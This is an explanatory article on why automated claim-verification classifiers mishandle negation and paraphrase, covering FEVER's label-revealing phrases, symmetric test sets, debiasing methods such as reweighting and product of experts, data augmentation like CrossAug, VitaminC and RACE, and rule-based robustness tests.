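# Why claim-checking classifiers miss negation and changes of meaning

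## How a verifier works and what a flipped claim tests

Automated claim checking is a natural language processing task in which a model, called a verifier, returns a verdict on whether a statement is true. Researchers also call the task fact verification or, for statements from news and politics, evidence-aware fake news detection. The statement is called the claim, and the verifier usually compares it with evidence, which may be a sentence from an encyclopaedia, a set of search results or facts stored as a graph. Most verifiers are neural networks that learned from thousands of claims with known verdicts, and many of them fail to change their verdict when someone inserts "not" into a claim.

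### Claims, evidence and labels

Thorne (2022), in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, writes the task as a function f(c, E), where c is the claim and E the evidence, with three possible values: supported, refuted and not enough information. These are the labels of FEVER, a large collection of claims about Wikipedia articles. Its human annotators judged whether the selected sentences alone gave a reader stronger reason to believe the claim or to disbelieve it. The sentences need not mention everything in the claim. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which a sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island is enough to refute. If the sentences don't give stronger reason either way, the claim is labelled not enough information, whether or not it is true. The labels describe the relation between claim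 and evidence, and Thorne warns against confusing that with a general test of truth.

Other work uses two labels, true and false. *Towards Robust Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection via Improving Semantic Perception* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) defines the task this way, with claims from the fact-checking websites Snopes and PolitiFact. PolitiFact's journalists rate claims on a six-step scale from "true" down to "pants on fire", so researchers have to merge the steps to get two labels. *Hierarchical Multi-head Attentive Network for Evidence-aware Fake News Detection* (2021) follows an earlier dataset in counting true, mostly true and half true as true, and the other three as false. A two-label verifier must return true or false even when the articles found for a claim don't show which it is.

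### From two texts to one verdict

A text encoder is a network that turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that a classifier can use to make a decision. *BERT* (2018) set out the basic design. The encoder splits the claim and evidence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them in one sequence, which starts with a special classification token, followed by the claim, a separator token and the evidence. Each token starts as a vector that encodes which word piece it is, its position and which of the two texts it belongs to. The sequence then passes through 12 layers in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. In each layer, self-attention recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. Because the claim and evidence are in one sequence, the vector for "opposes" in the claim can incorporate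 information from "voted against" in the evidence.

After the last layer, the classifier uses only the classification token's vector. Wu and colleagues feed it to a small two-layer network, which outputs a probability p that the claim is true. Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The loss is small when the right label has a high probability and grows steeply as that probability falls towards zero.

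Before any of this, the encoder is pretrained on ordinary text by learning to fill in masked words. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's general architecture in *RoBERTa* but trained it for longer and on ten times as much text, over 160 gigabytes rather than 16. They also dropped BERT's second training task, predicting whether one passage followed another. Both encoders take at most 512 tokens at a time. The articles gathered for a political claim are much longer, so Wu and colleagues first use a separate BERT model to rank the evidence sentences by relevance and keep the top five.

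Everything in the claim and the evidence that bears on the verdict has to get into the single summary vector, as *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this vector a suboptimal bottleneck because it discards useful information held in other tokens and intermediate layers. *BERT* also notes that the vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence without fine-tuning on a final task. Attention allows a "not" in the claim to affect the verdict, but whether it does depends on what the training on verdicts rewards. If a verifier can label the training claims correctly without using "not", training does little to make it encode the word in the summary vector.

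A graph encoder represents words, sentences or facts as linked nodes and passes information along the links, so each node's vector comes to reflect its neighbours. Wu and colleagues use the words of the claim as nodes and link words that are close together. An attention step brings in the evidence before a classifier predicts the verdict.

### Sensitivity and invariance

One way to test a verifier is to edit a claim whose correct verdict is known and leave the evidence unchanged. A flipped claim reverses the original meaning, which normally reverses the correct verdict too. A paraphrased claim changes the wording but keeps the meaning and the verdict. A sound verifier must change its verdict on the flipped claim (sensitivity) and keep it on the paraphrased one (invariance).

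Thorne illustrates paraphrasing and flipping with the claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". Wikipedia names Peter Yates as the director and D'Antoni as the producer, so the evidence refutes both this claim and its paraphrase, "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt". The same evidence supports the flipped claim, "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni".

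A verifier can easily meet either requirement alone. One that returns "false" for every input is perfectly invariant, and one that changes its verdict whenever any word changes is perfectly sensitive. Meeting both is harder because the size of an edit doesn't indicate whether the meaning has changed. Adding one word can reverse a claim, yet Wu and colleagues show a paraphrasing program turning the seven-word "Obama signs bill forgiving student loan debt" into a fifteen-word passive sentence with the same meaning.

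### A worked example: McCain and the death tax

In December 2007 Mitt Romney, John McCain's rival for the Republican presidential nomination, ran a television advertisement that claimed "McCain opposes repeal of the death tax", meaning the federal estate tax. Zink (2007), in *McCain wants to keep it on life support*, checked the claim for PolitiFact. The issue had come before the Senate at least three times, and McCain voted against permanent repeal each time. He also favoured an exemption for estates worth up to $10 million, under which about 95 per cent of the estates that filed estate tax returns in 2006 would have owed no tax. Zink rated the claim mostly true, which becomes "true" under the two-label scheme.

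To reach the right verdict from the evidence, a verifier given this claim and a sentence reporting the votes has to match the death tax with the estate tax, and voting against repeal with opposing repeal. The evidence then supports the claim. If the claim becomes "McCain does not oppose repeal of the death tax" and the evidence stays the same, the same matches hold, but the claim now denies the opposition that the votes show, so the correct verdict is false. If the original claim is instead paraphrased as "McCain is against abolishing the estate tax", the correct verdict is still true.

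The flipped claim keeps six of the original's seven words, while the paraphrase keeps only three. A verifier that judged by word overlap would wrongly treat the flipped claim as closer in meaning to the original than the paraphrase. Wu and colleagues tested GET, a graph-based verifier, on a slightly shortened version of the original and its negation, using the same evidence each time, and it returned "true" for both.

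However, someone could cite the exemption plan as a sign that McCain did not really oppose repeal, at least for most families, and the "mostly" in the rating reflects that reservation. The verdict the verifier should return depends partly on which articles the search retrieves.

### When negation does not reverse the label

Ideally, a verifier labels a claim "supported" if the evidence gives good reason to believe it, and "refuted" if the evidence gives good reason to believe its negation. Negating the claim therefore swaps these two labels. The third label, for evidence that cannot settle the claim, stays the same because such evidence cannot settle the negation either.

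Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough information" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence was the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer", since a person can hold two citizenships. That sentence also leaves "Shakira is not Canadian" undecided. When Thorne later generated negated claims as a test, he left out the undecided ones because they would have needed a new search for evidence.

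Quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some", cause a different problem. One of the programs that Wu and colleagues use to flip claims inserts a negation before the verb or after an auxiliary such as "can". It would turn "All birds can fly" into "All birds cannot fly", which can naturally be read to mean that no bird can fly. On that reading, both sentences are false. The correct negation is "Not all birds can fly", a claim that Thorne and colleagues quote from earlier work on common-sense reasoning.

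Scope is the part of a sentence that a negation covers. Colin Firth was born in 1960, so "Colin Firth was born in 1970" is false. In "Colin Firth was not born in 1970", the negation covers only the year, so the claim becomes true. In "Colin Firth was never born", it covers the birth itself, so the claim is still false. Thorne's list of rewriting rules includes "was never born", but only for supported claims, where the edit reverses the label even though it negates far more than it should.

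A presupposition is an assumption that remains when a sentence is negated. Thorne's annotation guidelines give the example "David Schwimmer finished acting in Friends in 2005", which is false because the series ended in 2004, so its negation is true. If the sentence instead named an actor who never appeared in the series, both "finished" and "did not finish" would wrongly presuppose that the actor had been in it. An annotator could reasonably reject both versions.

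Merged rating scales create another exception. If a claim is half true, its negation is presumably about half true as well, and the usual merging rule counts both as true. Half-true claims make up 19.8 per cent of the 13,581 claims in the PolitiFact collection that *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2021) uses. A test that automatically reverses every label will therefore count some correct verdicts as errors, so a verifier can score somewhat below perfect on flipped claims even if it recognises negation.

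### Accuracy, macro F1 and pair accuracy

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It overstates how well a verifier works when one label is much more common than the others. Of the 5,069 Snopes claims in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, 64.3 per cent are labelled "false", so a program that always returned "false" would be 64.3 per cent accurate without using the claim or the evidence.

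That trick works less well under macro F1. For each label, precision (P) is the share of verdicts with that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of claims belonging to that label that receive it. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high, and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over the labels. For GET on unedited Snopes claims, Wu and colleagues report an F1 of 70.5 for "true" and 89.5 for "false", which average to a macro F1 of 80.0.

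Neither score evaluates claims in pairs. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposes a stricter measure that groups slightly different inputs and counts a group as correct only if the model gets every input in it right. When the group consists of a claim and its flipped version, this measure is pair accuracy. A verifier that gets both claims wrong also changes its verdict between them, so a changed verdict alone does not make the pair correct.

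Different measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims, 70 false and 30 true, and gets all the false ones and 20 of the true ones right. Its accuracy is 90 per cent. F1 is 80.0 for "true" and 93.3 for "false", so macro F1 is 86.7. A program that always returned "false" would have 70 per cent accuracy but a macro F1 of only 41.2. If all 100 claims are then flipped, every label reverses cleanly and the verifier ignores "not", it will repeat its earlier verdicts, so the 90 correct ones become wrong and the 10 wrong ones become correct.

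| | 100 unedited claims | 100 flipped claims | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Macro F1 | 86.7 | 9.1 | 45.1 |
| Pair accuracy | – | – | 0% |

The 50 per cent does not depend on the numbers chosen. When there are two labels and negation reverses them, a verifier that ignores negation gets exactly one member of every pair right, however well it did on the unedited claims, so its pair accuracy is zero. Tossing a coin also gives 50 per cent accuracy on average, but a pair accuracy of about 25 per cent. Accuracy only restricts pair accuracy to a range, which *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) derives. With 150 correct verdicts over 100 pairs, for example, anywhere from 50 to 75 pairs can be fully correct.

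A second verifier might agree with the first on all 100 unedited claims but reverse its verdict whenever a claim is flipped. Its pair accuracy would be 90 per cent. The unedited claims alone could not distinguish the two verifiers, even if both scored 100 per cent, because they include only one member of each pair. A few naturally negated claims in the test set would not help much, since a verifier may get those right for some other reason, such as their topic or a phrase that is common in false claims. Wu and colleagues suspect a similar gap in the training data, where claims usually differ so much in wording and meaning that a model can label them correctly without capturing the details that flipping a claim changes.

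## Words that give the label away in FEVER

FEVER is the dataset on which most verifiers of its period were trained. A verifier can score well on it by treating "not" as a sign that a claim is false, without working out how the word changes the claim's meaning. Researchers described this flaw in 2019 and spent the next few years trying to correct it, first by changing how verifiers learned from FEVER and later by changing the data. This older work mostly used encoders of BERT's size, which are much smaller than current language models.

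### How annotators wrote the false claims

Thorne and colleagues collected FEVER's 185,445 claims by asking annotators to write claims based on facts in Wikipedia sentences, and then to alter those claims. An annotator could reword a claim, negate it, replace something in it with a similar or dissimilar thing, or make it more general or more specific. Annotators then labelled every claim without knowing which sentence it came from.

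Annotators normally started from a sentence that was true according to Wikipedia, so negating it produced a claim that Wikipedia refutes. They could write a negated claim that Wikipedia supports only by starting from a false sentence, or from a fact that Wikipedia itself states in the negative. Encyclopaedias mostly describe what is the case, so negated claims were concentrated under the "Refuted" label. In trials, most annotators also struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues made the annotation interface highlight alterations containing the word, to discourage trivial negations. This may be partly why so many of FEVER's false claims use phrases such as "failed to" and "yet to" instead.

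### Ranking the phrases

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, measured how well the phrases in a claim predict its label. The obvious measure is p(l|w), the share of a phrase w's occurrences that fall in claims with label l. However, it favours rare phrases, since one that occurs only once gets a perfect score for whatever label that claim happens to have. They used local mutual information (LMI) instead, which also takes account of frequency:

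LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l|w) / p(l) )

Here p(w, l) is the number of times w occurs in claims labelled l, divided by the total number of phrase occurrences in the dataset, and p(l) is the overall share of the label. The logarithm is positive if the phrase occurs with the label more often than expected from the label's share. Multiplying by p(w, l) ranks rare phrases lower.

The top two-word phrase for "refuted" is "did not". In the training set, 83 per cent of its occurrences are in refuted claims, although just 29,775 of the 145,449 training claims, or 20.5 per cent, have that label. If we approximate p(l) as 0.205 and use natural logarithms, the second factor is log(0.83/0.205), or about 1.40. Schuster and colleagues report an LMI of 0.001478, so p(w, l) is about 0.00106, which means that roughly one in every 950 two-word sequences in the training claims is a "did not" in a refuted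 claim. "Yet to" predicts the label better, at 90 per cent, but it appears less than half as often in refuted claims, so its LMI is only 0.000721.

Most of the other phrases in the top ten are also negative: "does not", "refused to", "failed to", "unable to". They predict the refuted label just as well on the development set, the separate claims that researchers use to evaluate their models, where 90 per cent of the occurrences of "did not" and 97 per cent of those of "refused to" are in refuted claims. A verifier that relies on these phrases therefore also scores higher on the usual evaluation. Other labels have their own cues, such as "at least" for supported claims, but these carry over to the development set less reliably. Schuster and colleagues estimate that the top thousand phrases could reveal the label of about 34 per cent of the refuted development claims, 33 per cent of the supported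 ones and 16 per cent of those with not enough information.

A verifier that has learned this shortcut fails differently from one that ignores "not". It labels negated claims "refuted", which is correct when the original claim was true but wrong when the original was false, because the negated claim is then supported. A test that negated only true claims would make such a verifier look as if it understood negation.

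### What a verifier can do without evidence

A classifier can often predict a claim's label from its wording alone. Schuster and colleagues trained a BERT classifier without evidence, and it reached 61.7 per cent accuracy on the three labels, compared with 33.3 per cent for always choosing the same label. NSMN, a leading system in the FEVER competition, reached 69.7 per cent with evidence.

BERT trained on Wikipedia, so it might have done this partly by recognising some claims as false. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained InferSent, an older sentence encoder, on the claims alone. It scored 57.3 per cent with word vectors learned from other text and 54.1 per cent with random initial vectors, which contain no knowledge of the world. Most of InferSent's advantage over chance therefore came from patterns in the FEVER claims.

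In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) repeated the comparison with RoBERTa, which scored 61.5 per cent on claims alone and 88.9 per cent with evidence. When they left out the claims with not enough information, the scores were 79.1 and 92.2 per cent. Always choosing one of the two remaining labels would score about 50 per cent, so the claim's wording alone accounts for more than two thirds of RoBERTa's gain over that baseline.

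Classifiers can also predict the labels of real political claims from the claims alone. On MultiFC, a collection of claims from fact-checking sites, RoBERTa scored slightly higher with only the claim (46.0 per cent) than with a second text as well (44.8). Thorne and Vlachos attribute this to political viewpoints in the claims rather than to annotators' habits. They also note that the second text in MultiFC is not really evidence. In FEVER, the evidence determines the label, and RoBERTa clearly benefits from it.

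High claim-only accuracy proves that a shortcut exists, but a verifier that also sees the evidence might not use it. Testing whether it does requires claims for which the shortcut predicts one label and the evidence supports another.

### The symmetric test set

Schuster and colleagues wrote such claims by hand. They started from a FEVER claim and its evidence and composed a second claim and a second piece of evidence that stated a contrary fact but had the same relation to each other. They then combined each claim with each piece of evidence, which gave four pairs. One of their examples, with the evidence slightly reworded, starts from a false claim about the basketball player Magic Johnson:

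| Claim | Evidence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons. | Refuted |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | The Giants were his only team. | Refuted |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | The Giants were his only team. | Supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons. | Supported |

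Each claim and each piece of evidence appears once with each label. Every phrase, including "did not", therefore appears equally often with each label, and a model that sees only the claim cannot exceed 50 per cent accuracy. The full set has 956 claim-evidence pairs, built from 239 original ones. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94 per cent of the time.

NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8 per cent on FEVER's supported and refuted development claims to 58.7 per cent on the new pairs. BERT's fell from 86.2 to 58.3, and that of ESIM, an older network that reads text word by word, fell from 80.8 to 55.9. These networks work in different ways but score within three points of each other on the new pairs, which suggests that the problem comes from the training data they share.

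NSMN's score of 58.7 per cent still suggests that it made more than slight use of the evidence. Schuster and colleagues picked the 239 original pairs from those that NSMN already judged correctly. If it had ignored the evidence, it would have repeated its verdict on the original claim when the evidence changed, and been wrong. It would also have given the new claim the same verdict with both pieces of evidence, and been right once. It would therefore have judged one in three new pairs correctly. If the reported score covers only the new pairs, as the heading in their results suggests, that score is well above one in three.

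The fall also has more than one possible cause. Much of the new evidence is untrue. For example, Johnson never played for the Giants, and a model that learned about him in pretraining may rely on that instead of the evidence. Not all the quadruples involve negation, either. In one, "Tim Roth is an English actor" becomes "Tim Roth is an American actor". The symmetric set tests whether a verifier compares the claim with the evidence, but only some of its pairs test whether it interprets "not" correctly.

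### Reweighting the training claims

Schuster and colleagues thought it too expensive to write a large symmetric training set, so they changed how much each existing example counts. If eight of ten claims containing "did not" are refuted and two are supported, counting each supported one four times makes the phrase uninformative. A claim contains many phrases, however, and a weight that balances one may unbalance another. They therefore chose all the weights together. Each example i has an extra weight α_i, which can't be negative, and for each phrase j and label c, b_j^c is the weighted share of the claims containing j that have label c. They minimised

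Σ_j max_c b_j^c + λ‖α‖₂

The first term is small if no phrase strongly favours one label, and the second keeps the weights from growing too large. Training then multiplies the loss on example i by 1 + α_i.

As intended, the weighting cut the share of "did not" that counted towards "refuted" from 83 to 35 per cent, close to an even split among three labels. It had much less effect on the verifiers. On the symmetric set, BERT's score rose from 58.3 to 61.6 per cent and ESIM's from 55.9 to 59.3. On ordinary FEVER claims, BERT lost 1.6 points and ESIM 4.8.

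Part of the reason may be that the weights only balance phrases within the claims. A verifier can still use combinations of words that the weights don't balance, and it rarely gets the same claim with different evidence and a different label. Without such pairs, it can stop using "did not" as a sign of falsehood but not learn to use it for anything else.

### Product of experts

Reweighting needs a list of phrases. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, let a claim-only model find the cues. They trained it alongside the full verifier and multiplied the two models' probabilities, a technique called product of experts. If p_B(k) is the claim-only model's probability for label k and p_M(k) the verifier's, the combined probability of the correct label y is

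p_C(y) = p_B(y) p_M(y) / Σ_k p_B(k) p_M(k)

Training adjusts the verifier to reduce −log p_C(y). Afterwards they discarded the claim-only model and used the verifier by itself.

Suppose there are two labels, the verifier gives each a probability of 0.5, and the claim-only model gives "refuted" 0.9 because the claim contains "did not". If the claim is refuted, the combined probability of the correct label is 0.9 and the loss is only 0.11, compared with 0.69 for the verifier alone, so the example changes the verifier little. If the claim is supported, the combined probability of the correct label is 0.1 and the loss is 2.30, which gives the verifier a much stronger push to use evidence that outweighs the wording.

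They also tried a more direct version, debiased focal loss, which multiplies the verifier's usual loss by (1 − p_B(y))², where p_B(y) is the probability the claim-only model gives to the correct label. If that probability is 90 per cent, the loss for that example falls to a hundredth of its usual value.

On the symmetric set, product of experts raised BERT's score from 56.5 to 66.3 per cent, and debiased focal loss raised it to 64.0. Focal loss lowered the score on ordinary FEVER claims by about three points. It is less clear whether product of experts does the same, because several groups repeated the experiment and got different results. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, used a simpler claim-only model, trained beforehand. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, replaced the claim-only model with a very small BERT that was also given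 the evidence, on the theory that a weak model picks up shortcuts without anyone having to name them. Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, reran product of experts as a comparison for their own method.

| Product of experts with BERT | Symmetric set | Ordinary FEVER claims |
|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 56.5 → 66.3 | 86.0 → 86.5 |
| Utama and colleagues | 57.9 → 61.7 | 85.8 → 83.3 |
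| Sanh and colleagues | 55.1 → 60.0 | 85.6 → 82.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 58.8 → 65.3 | 86.2 → 86.5 |

Even the original figure of 86.5 is uncertain, because Sanh and colleagues quote it as 84.5. The lower figure would turn a small gain on ordinary claims into a loss of 1.5 points.

Utama and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy they found to examples that the claim-only model solves easily. These hardly affect training, so the verifier in effect learns from a smaller dataset. Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example but discourages certainty about the easy ones. They train an ordinary verifier, then move its probabilities closer to an even split the more confidently the claim-only model predicts the correct label. They then train a second verifier to reproduce the adjusted probabilities. The second verifier scored 86.4 per cent on ordinary claims, slightly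 above plain BERT, and 60.5 per cent on the symmetric set, a gain of 2.6 points.

Product of experts can weaken any cue that a claim-only model can learn, so it covers more than reweighting. But even in the best result, the model gets about a third of the symmetric pairs wrong. Like reweighting, product of experts changes the emphasis on existing examples without adding new ones. If FEVER has few claims that contain "not" and are supported by the evidence, training can emphasise those few but cannot make them more varied.

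### Fine-tuning on a few hundred pairs

Thorne and Vlachos added symmetric examples to the verifiers' training. They used a later version of the set, which has 1,420 pairs split into two halves. After ordinary training on FEVER, they trained the verifiers further on one half, about 700 pairs, and tested them on the other.

Further training of this kind tends to overwrite what a network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It was a particular risk here because the symmetric pairs have only two of FEVER's three labels, so a verifier could forget when to return "not enough information". Elastic weight consolidation reduces the damage by making it costly to change the parameters that matter most to the original task:

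L(θ) = L_FT(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

L_FT is the loss on the new pairs, θ_i* is the value of parameter i after the original training, and F_i is an estimate of how much the model's predictions on FEVER depend on that parameter. Thorne and Vlachos computed F_i by squaring the gradients on a sample of FEVER examples. The penalty keeps parameters with a large F_i near their old values and lets those with a small F_i change freely. λ controls the overall strength of the penalty.

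| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| FEVER and new pairs mixed | 86.9 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| FEVER, then new pairs | 78.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| The same with elastic weight consolidation | 82.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |

The penalty recovered some of the lost accuracy on FEVER, 3.4 points for BERT and 2.6 for RoBERTa, but lowered accuracy on the symmetric set by one or two points. The starting scores are much higher than in the earlier studies, at least partly because the newer test set is easier. Utama and colleagues also found it easier, with plain BERT scoring 64.4 per cent on it and 57.9 on the older one. Gains can therefore be compared only within a study.

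RoBERTa's result with the mixed data is perhaps the most informative. Adding some 700 pairs to a training set more than a hundred times as large raised its symmetric score by almost nine points without lowering its FEVER score. An encoder that could not represent the relevant differences would not have improved so much from so few examples. Still, the method requires people to write the pairs, and because the same procedure produced the training half and the test half, part of the gain may come from learning the pairs' style.

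### Making the pairs automatically: CrossAug

CrossAug removed the need to write altered claims and evidence by hand. Lee and colleagues trained a text generator, BART, on pairs of true and false claims. They then gave it supported FEVER claims, such as "Little Miss Sunshine was filmed over 30 days", and it rewrote each as a claim that the evidence refutes, in this case "Little Miss Sunshine was filmed less than 10 days". A program found the words that differed between the two claims, searched for the original words in the evidence and made the same replacement there, which changed the filming time in the evidence to "less than 10 days".

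Pairing each of the two claims with each of the two versions of the evidence gives four pairs, three of them new, as in the symmetric set. The program did not change the evidence if more than three words of the claim had changed, because longer replacements often made the sentence nonsensical. It then kept only the new claim with the old evidence, labelled "refuted".

BERT's score on the symmetric set rose from 58.8 to 68.9 per cent, 3.6 points more than product of experts achieved in the same study. Its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell by 0.8 points, but it gained 2.1 points on a set of claims designed to mislead FEVER-trained verifiers and 3.4 on Fool Me Twice, a collection that players wrote in a game. More data alone made little difference. Adding automatic paraphrases of the claims raised the symmetric score by only 0.3 points, and random word swaps and synonym replacements lowered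 it by 0.2.

The most informative experiment tested the two halves of the method separately. BERT reached 61.0 per cent with only the new false claims and 67.1 per cent with only the edited evidence. The false claims probably helped so little because they all come from supported claims and are all labelled "refuted". Where the generator inserted a negation, the new example strengthens the link between negation and falsehood that the method was supposed to break. Edited evidence gives the verifier the same claim with a different label, so the claim alone cannot determine the label.

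CrossAug's weak point is negation. If the generator replaces "over 30 days", the program can look those words up in the evidence. If it only inserts "not", there may be nothing to look up, and then the program creates no supported example with "not" in the claim. Lee and colleagues got only 0.58 new pairs per original pair, even though a supported claim could yield three and more than half of FEVER's training claims are supported. The program must therefore have often stopped early or skipped a claim altogether.

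The method also helped when there was little training data. BERT did better on the symmetric set after training on 1 per cent of FEVER plus the generated pairs than after training on all of FEVER without them. With 1 per cent of FEVER, product of experts brought little or no improvement, except on Fool Me Twice.

### Real revisions: VitaminC

Invented evidence often contradicts the real world. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) instead uses real evidence from Wikipedia's edit history. Its VitaminC dataset draws on more than 100,000 revisions in which an editor altered a fact, so each revision provides two almost identical passages that disagree on one point.

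Annotators wrote two claims for each revision, one to fit the old passage and one to fit the new. Suppose an editor updates a film's takings from $90 million to $120 million. The claim "The film took more than $100 million" conflicts with the old passage and agrees with the new one, and "The film took less than $100 million" does the reverse. As in the symmetric set, the two claims and two passages make four pairs. Including synthetic revisions based on FEVER, the dataset has over 400,000 pairs, several hundred times as many as the symmetric set.

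A claim-only model scores only about 50 per cent on these pairs. Training on VitaminC improved accuracy by 10 per cent on adversarial fact verification, which uses claims chosen to defeat verifiers, and by 6 per cent on adversarial natural language inference, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It also made verifiers more responsive to the evidence. A verifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict after a revision 56 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent after training on VitaminC.

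Because the real revisions come from editors correcting or updating facts, they offer plausible evidence both for and against a claim. However, about half of the claims written for them involve numbers, and researchers in 2026 used VitaminC to test verifiers trained on numerical claims. A verifier can learn from VitaminC that 90 and 120 million are on different sides of 100 million and still learn little about "not". It has to compare the claim with the evidence to do well, but it may learn to compare only the kinds of detail that editors tend to change.

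### Claims that need several pieces of evidence

CrossAug's search and replace works when one sentence settles the claim. In *Explain, Edit, Generate*, Zhu, Si and colleagues (2023) tried to create counterfactual examples, edited versions with the opposite label, for claims that need several sentences of evidence. One such claim is about the Ford Fusion, a car that the best newcomer of the 1997 CART racing season drives in another series. One evidence sentence dates the car's introduction, another names Patrick Carpentier as its driver, and a third names him as the best newcomer. The claim doesn't mention Carpentier, but his name links the last two sentences, so changing it in only one of them would leave a claim that the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

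Their method, RACE, first identifies the words in the evidence that matter to the verdict. If the original claim is supported, an editing step replaces dates, places and numbers among those words with others of the same kind, or swaps people and organisations between sentences. It makes each replacement throughout the evidence to keep the pieces linked. A verifier then checks that the edited evidence refutes the original claim. A text generator writes new claims to fit the edited evidence, using at least one of the selected names, dates or numbers from each piece. The original evidence should refute these new claims. If the original claim is refuted, the generator instead uses the unedited evidence to write supported claims. Finally, a verifier discards candidates whose label has not changed, and the program keeps the remaining one closest to the original claim.

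Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 18,171 claims from HOVER, a collection of multi-step claims. In one version they added 8,746 examples from RACE, and accuracy rose on seven of the nine development sets, but usually by about a point or less. It rose from 82.6 to 83.2 per cent on HOVER, from 62.8 to 65.4 on scientific claims and from 48.7 to 52.9 on political ones, and it fell from 76.7 to 75.1 on FEVER and from 67.1 to 66.5 on VitaminC. In a version with a larger text generator, accuracy rose on both FEVER and VitaminC but fell on the political claims, so the pattern did not hold across versions.

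CrossAug did worse here. It lowered accuracy on seven of the nine sets, including by almost 11 points on FEVER and 14 on public health claims. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, it returned the original claim unchanged. Its gains on single-sentence evidence evidently depended on edits that do not work on longer chains of evidence.

RACE produces examples in which the facts differ and the claim's wording varies widely, but none of its editing rules negates anything, so it was not designed to teach classifiers how "not" changes a claim. Zhu and colleagues present this as an advantage, noting that the rival methods, including ChatGPT, mostly add "not" or swap in an antonym. They report that 95 per cent of RACE's claims reverse the label, compared with 42 per cent of ChatGPT's and 31 per cent of CrossAug's. But they measured this with a RoBERTa classifier trained on HOVER, much like the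 one that had already filtered RACE's claims, which favours RACE. And if that classifier tends to assign the same label after someone inserts "not", it will have counted some valid negations as failures.

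## The same edits tried on many systems

Schuster and colleagues had to write new evidence by hand for the symmetric set, which kept it small. Other researchers used programs to edit only the claims, so they could test many systems on thousands of edited claims. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) count 38 attacks that edit or invent claims, and find no agreed set of models and measures for comparing them. They also argue that an attack is informative only if the claims stay fluent and correctly labelled.

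### Sixty-five rules for FEVER claims

In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) found the most common phrases in FEVER's training claims, such as "is a" and "directed by", and wrote 65 rules for rewriting claims that contain them.

| Edit | Rules | Claim pattern | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept | 23 | X was directed by Y | Y is the director of X |
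| Simple negation | 19 | X was an Y | X was not an Y |
| Complex negation | 23 | X was directed by Y | There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y |

Complex negation both rewords and negates a claim. Thorne and Vlachos negated only claims labelled supported or refuted. In FEVER's development set, 2,708 claims matched at least one rule and produced 29,495 new claims, about eleven each.

They tested the four best systems from the first FEVER competition: NSMN, HexaF and the entries from the teams Athene and Papelo. Papelo's system used a transformer, the same type of network as BERT. They also tested two baselines that found evidence with TF-IDF, a search method based on shared words. One baseline passed the evidence to ESIM, and the other passed it to Decomposable Attention (DA), a network that matches words between the claim and the evidence, ignoring their order. Finally, they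 gave ESIM and DA the annotators' evidence so that search errors could not affect the verdict. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each system lost.

| System | All edits | Meaning kept | Simple negation | Complex negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA, annotators' evidence | 19.9 | 11.9 | 32.1 | 39.7 |
| ESIM, annotators' evidence | 20.1 | 16.2 | 30.7 | 32.6 |
| DA, TF-IDF | 11.3 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 19.3 |
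| ESIM, TF-IDF | 11.4 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| NSMN | 22.1 | 20.7 | 21.8 | 30.8 |
| HexaF | 23.2 | 21.5 | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| Athene | 29.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 | 18.2 |
| Papelo | 19.0 | 15.4 | 25.7 | 39.3 |

The column for all edits comes from a sample with equal numbers of each label, so it is not an average of the other three columns.

The baselines seem the most robust only because their scores were already low before the edits. They started at about 50 per cent on the balanced sample with TF-IDF evidence. When the same two networks used the annotators' evidence, they started at about 87 per cent and lost almost twice as much.

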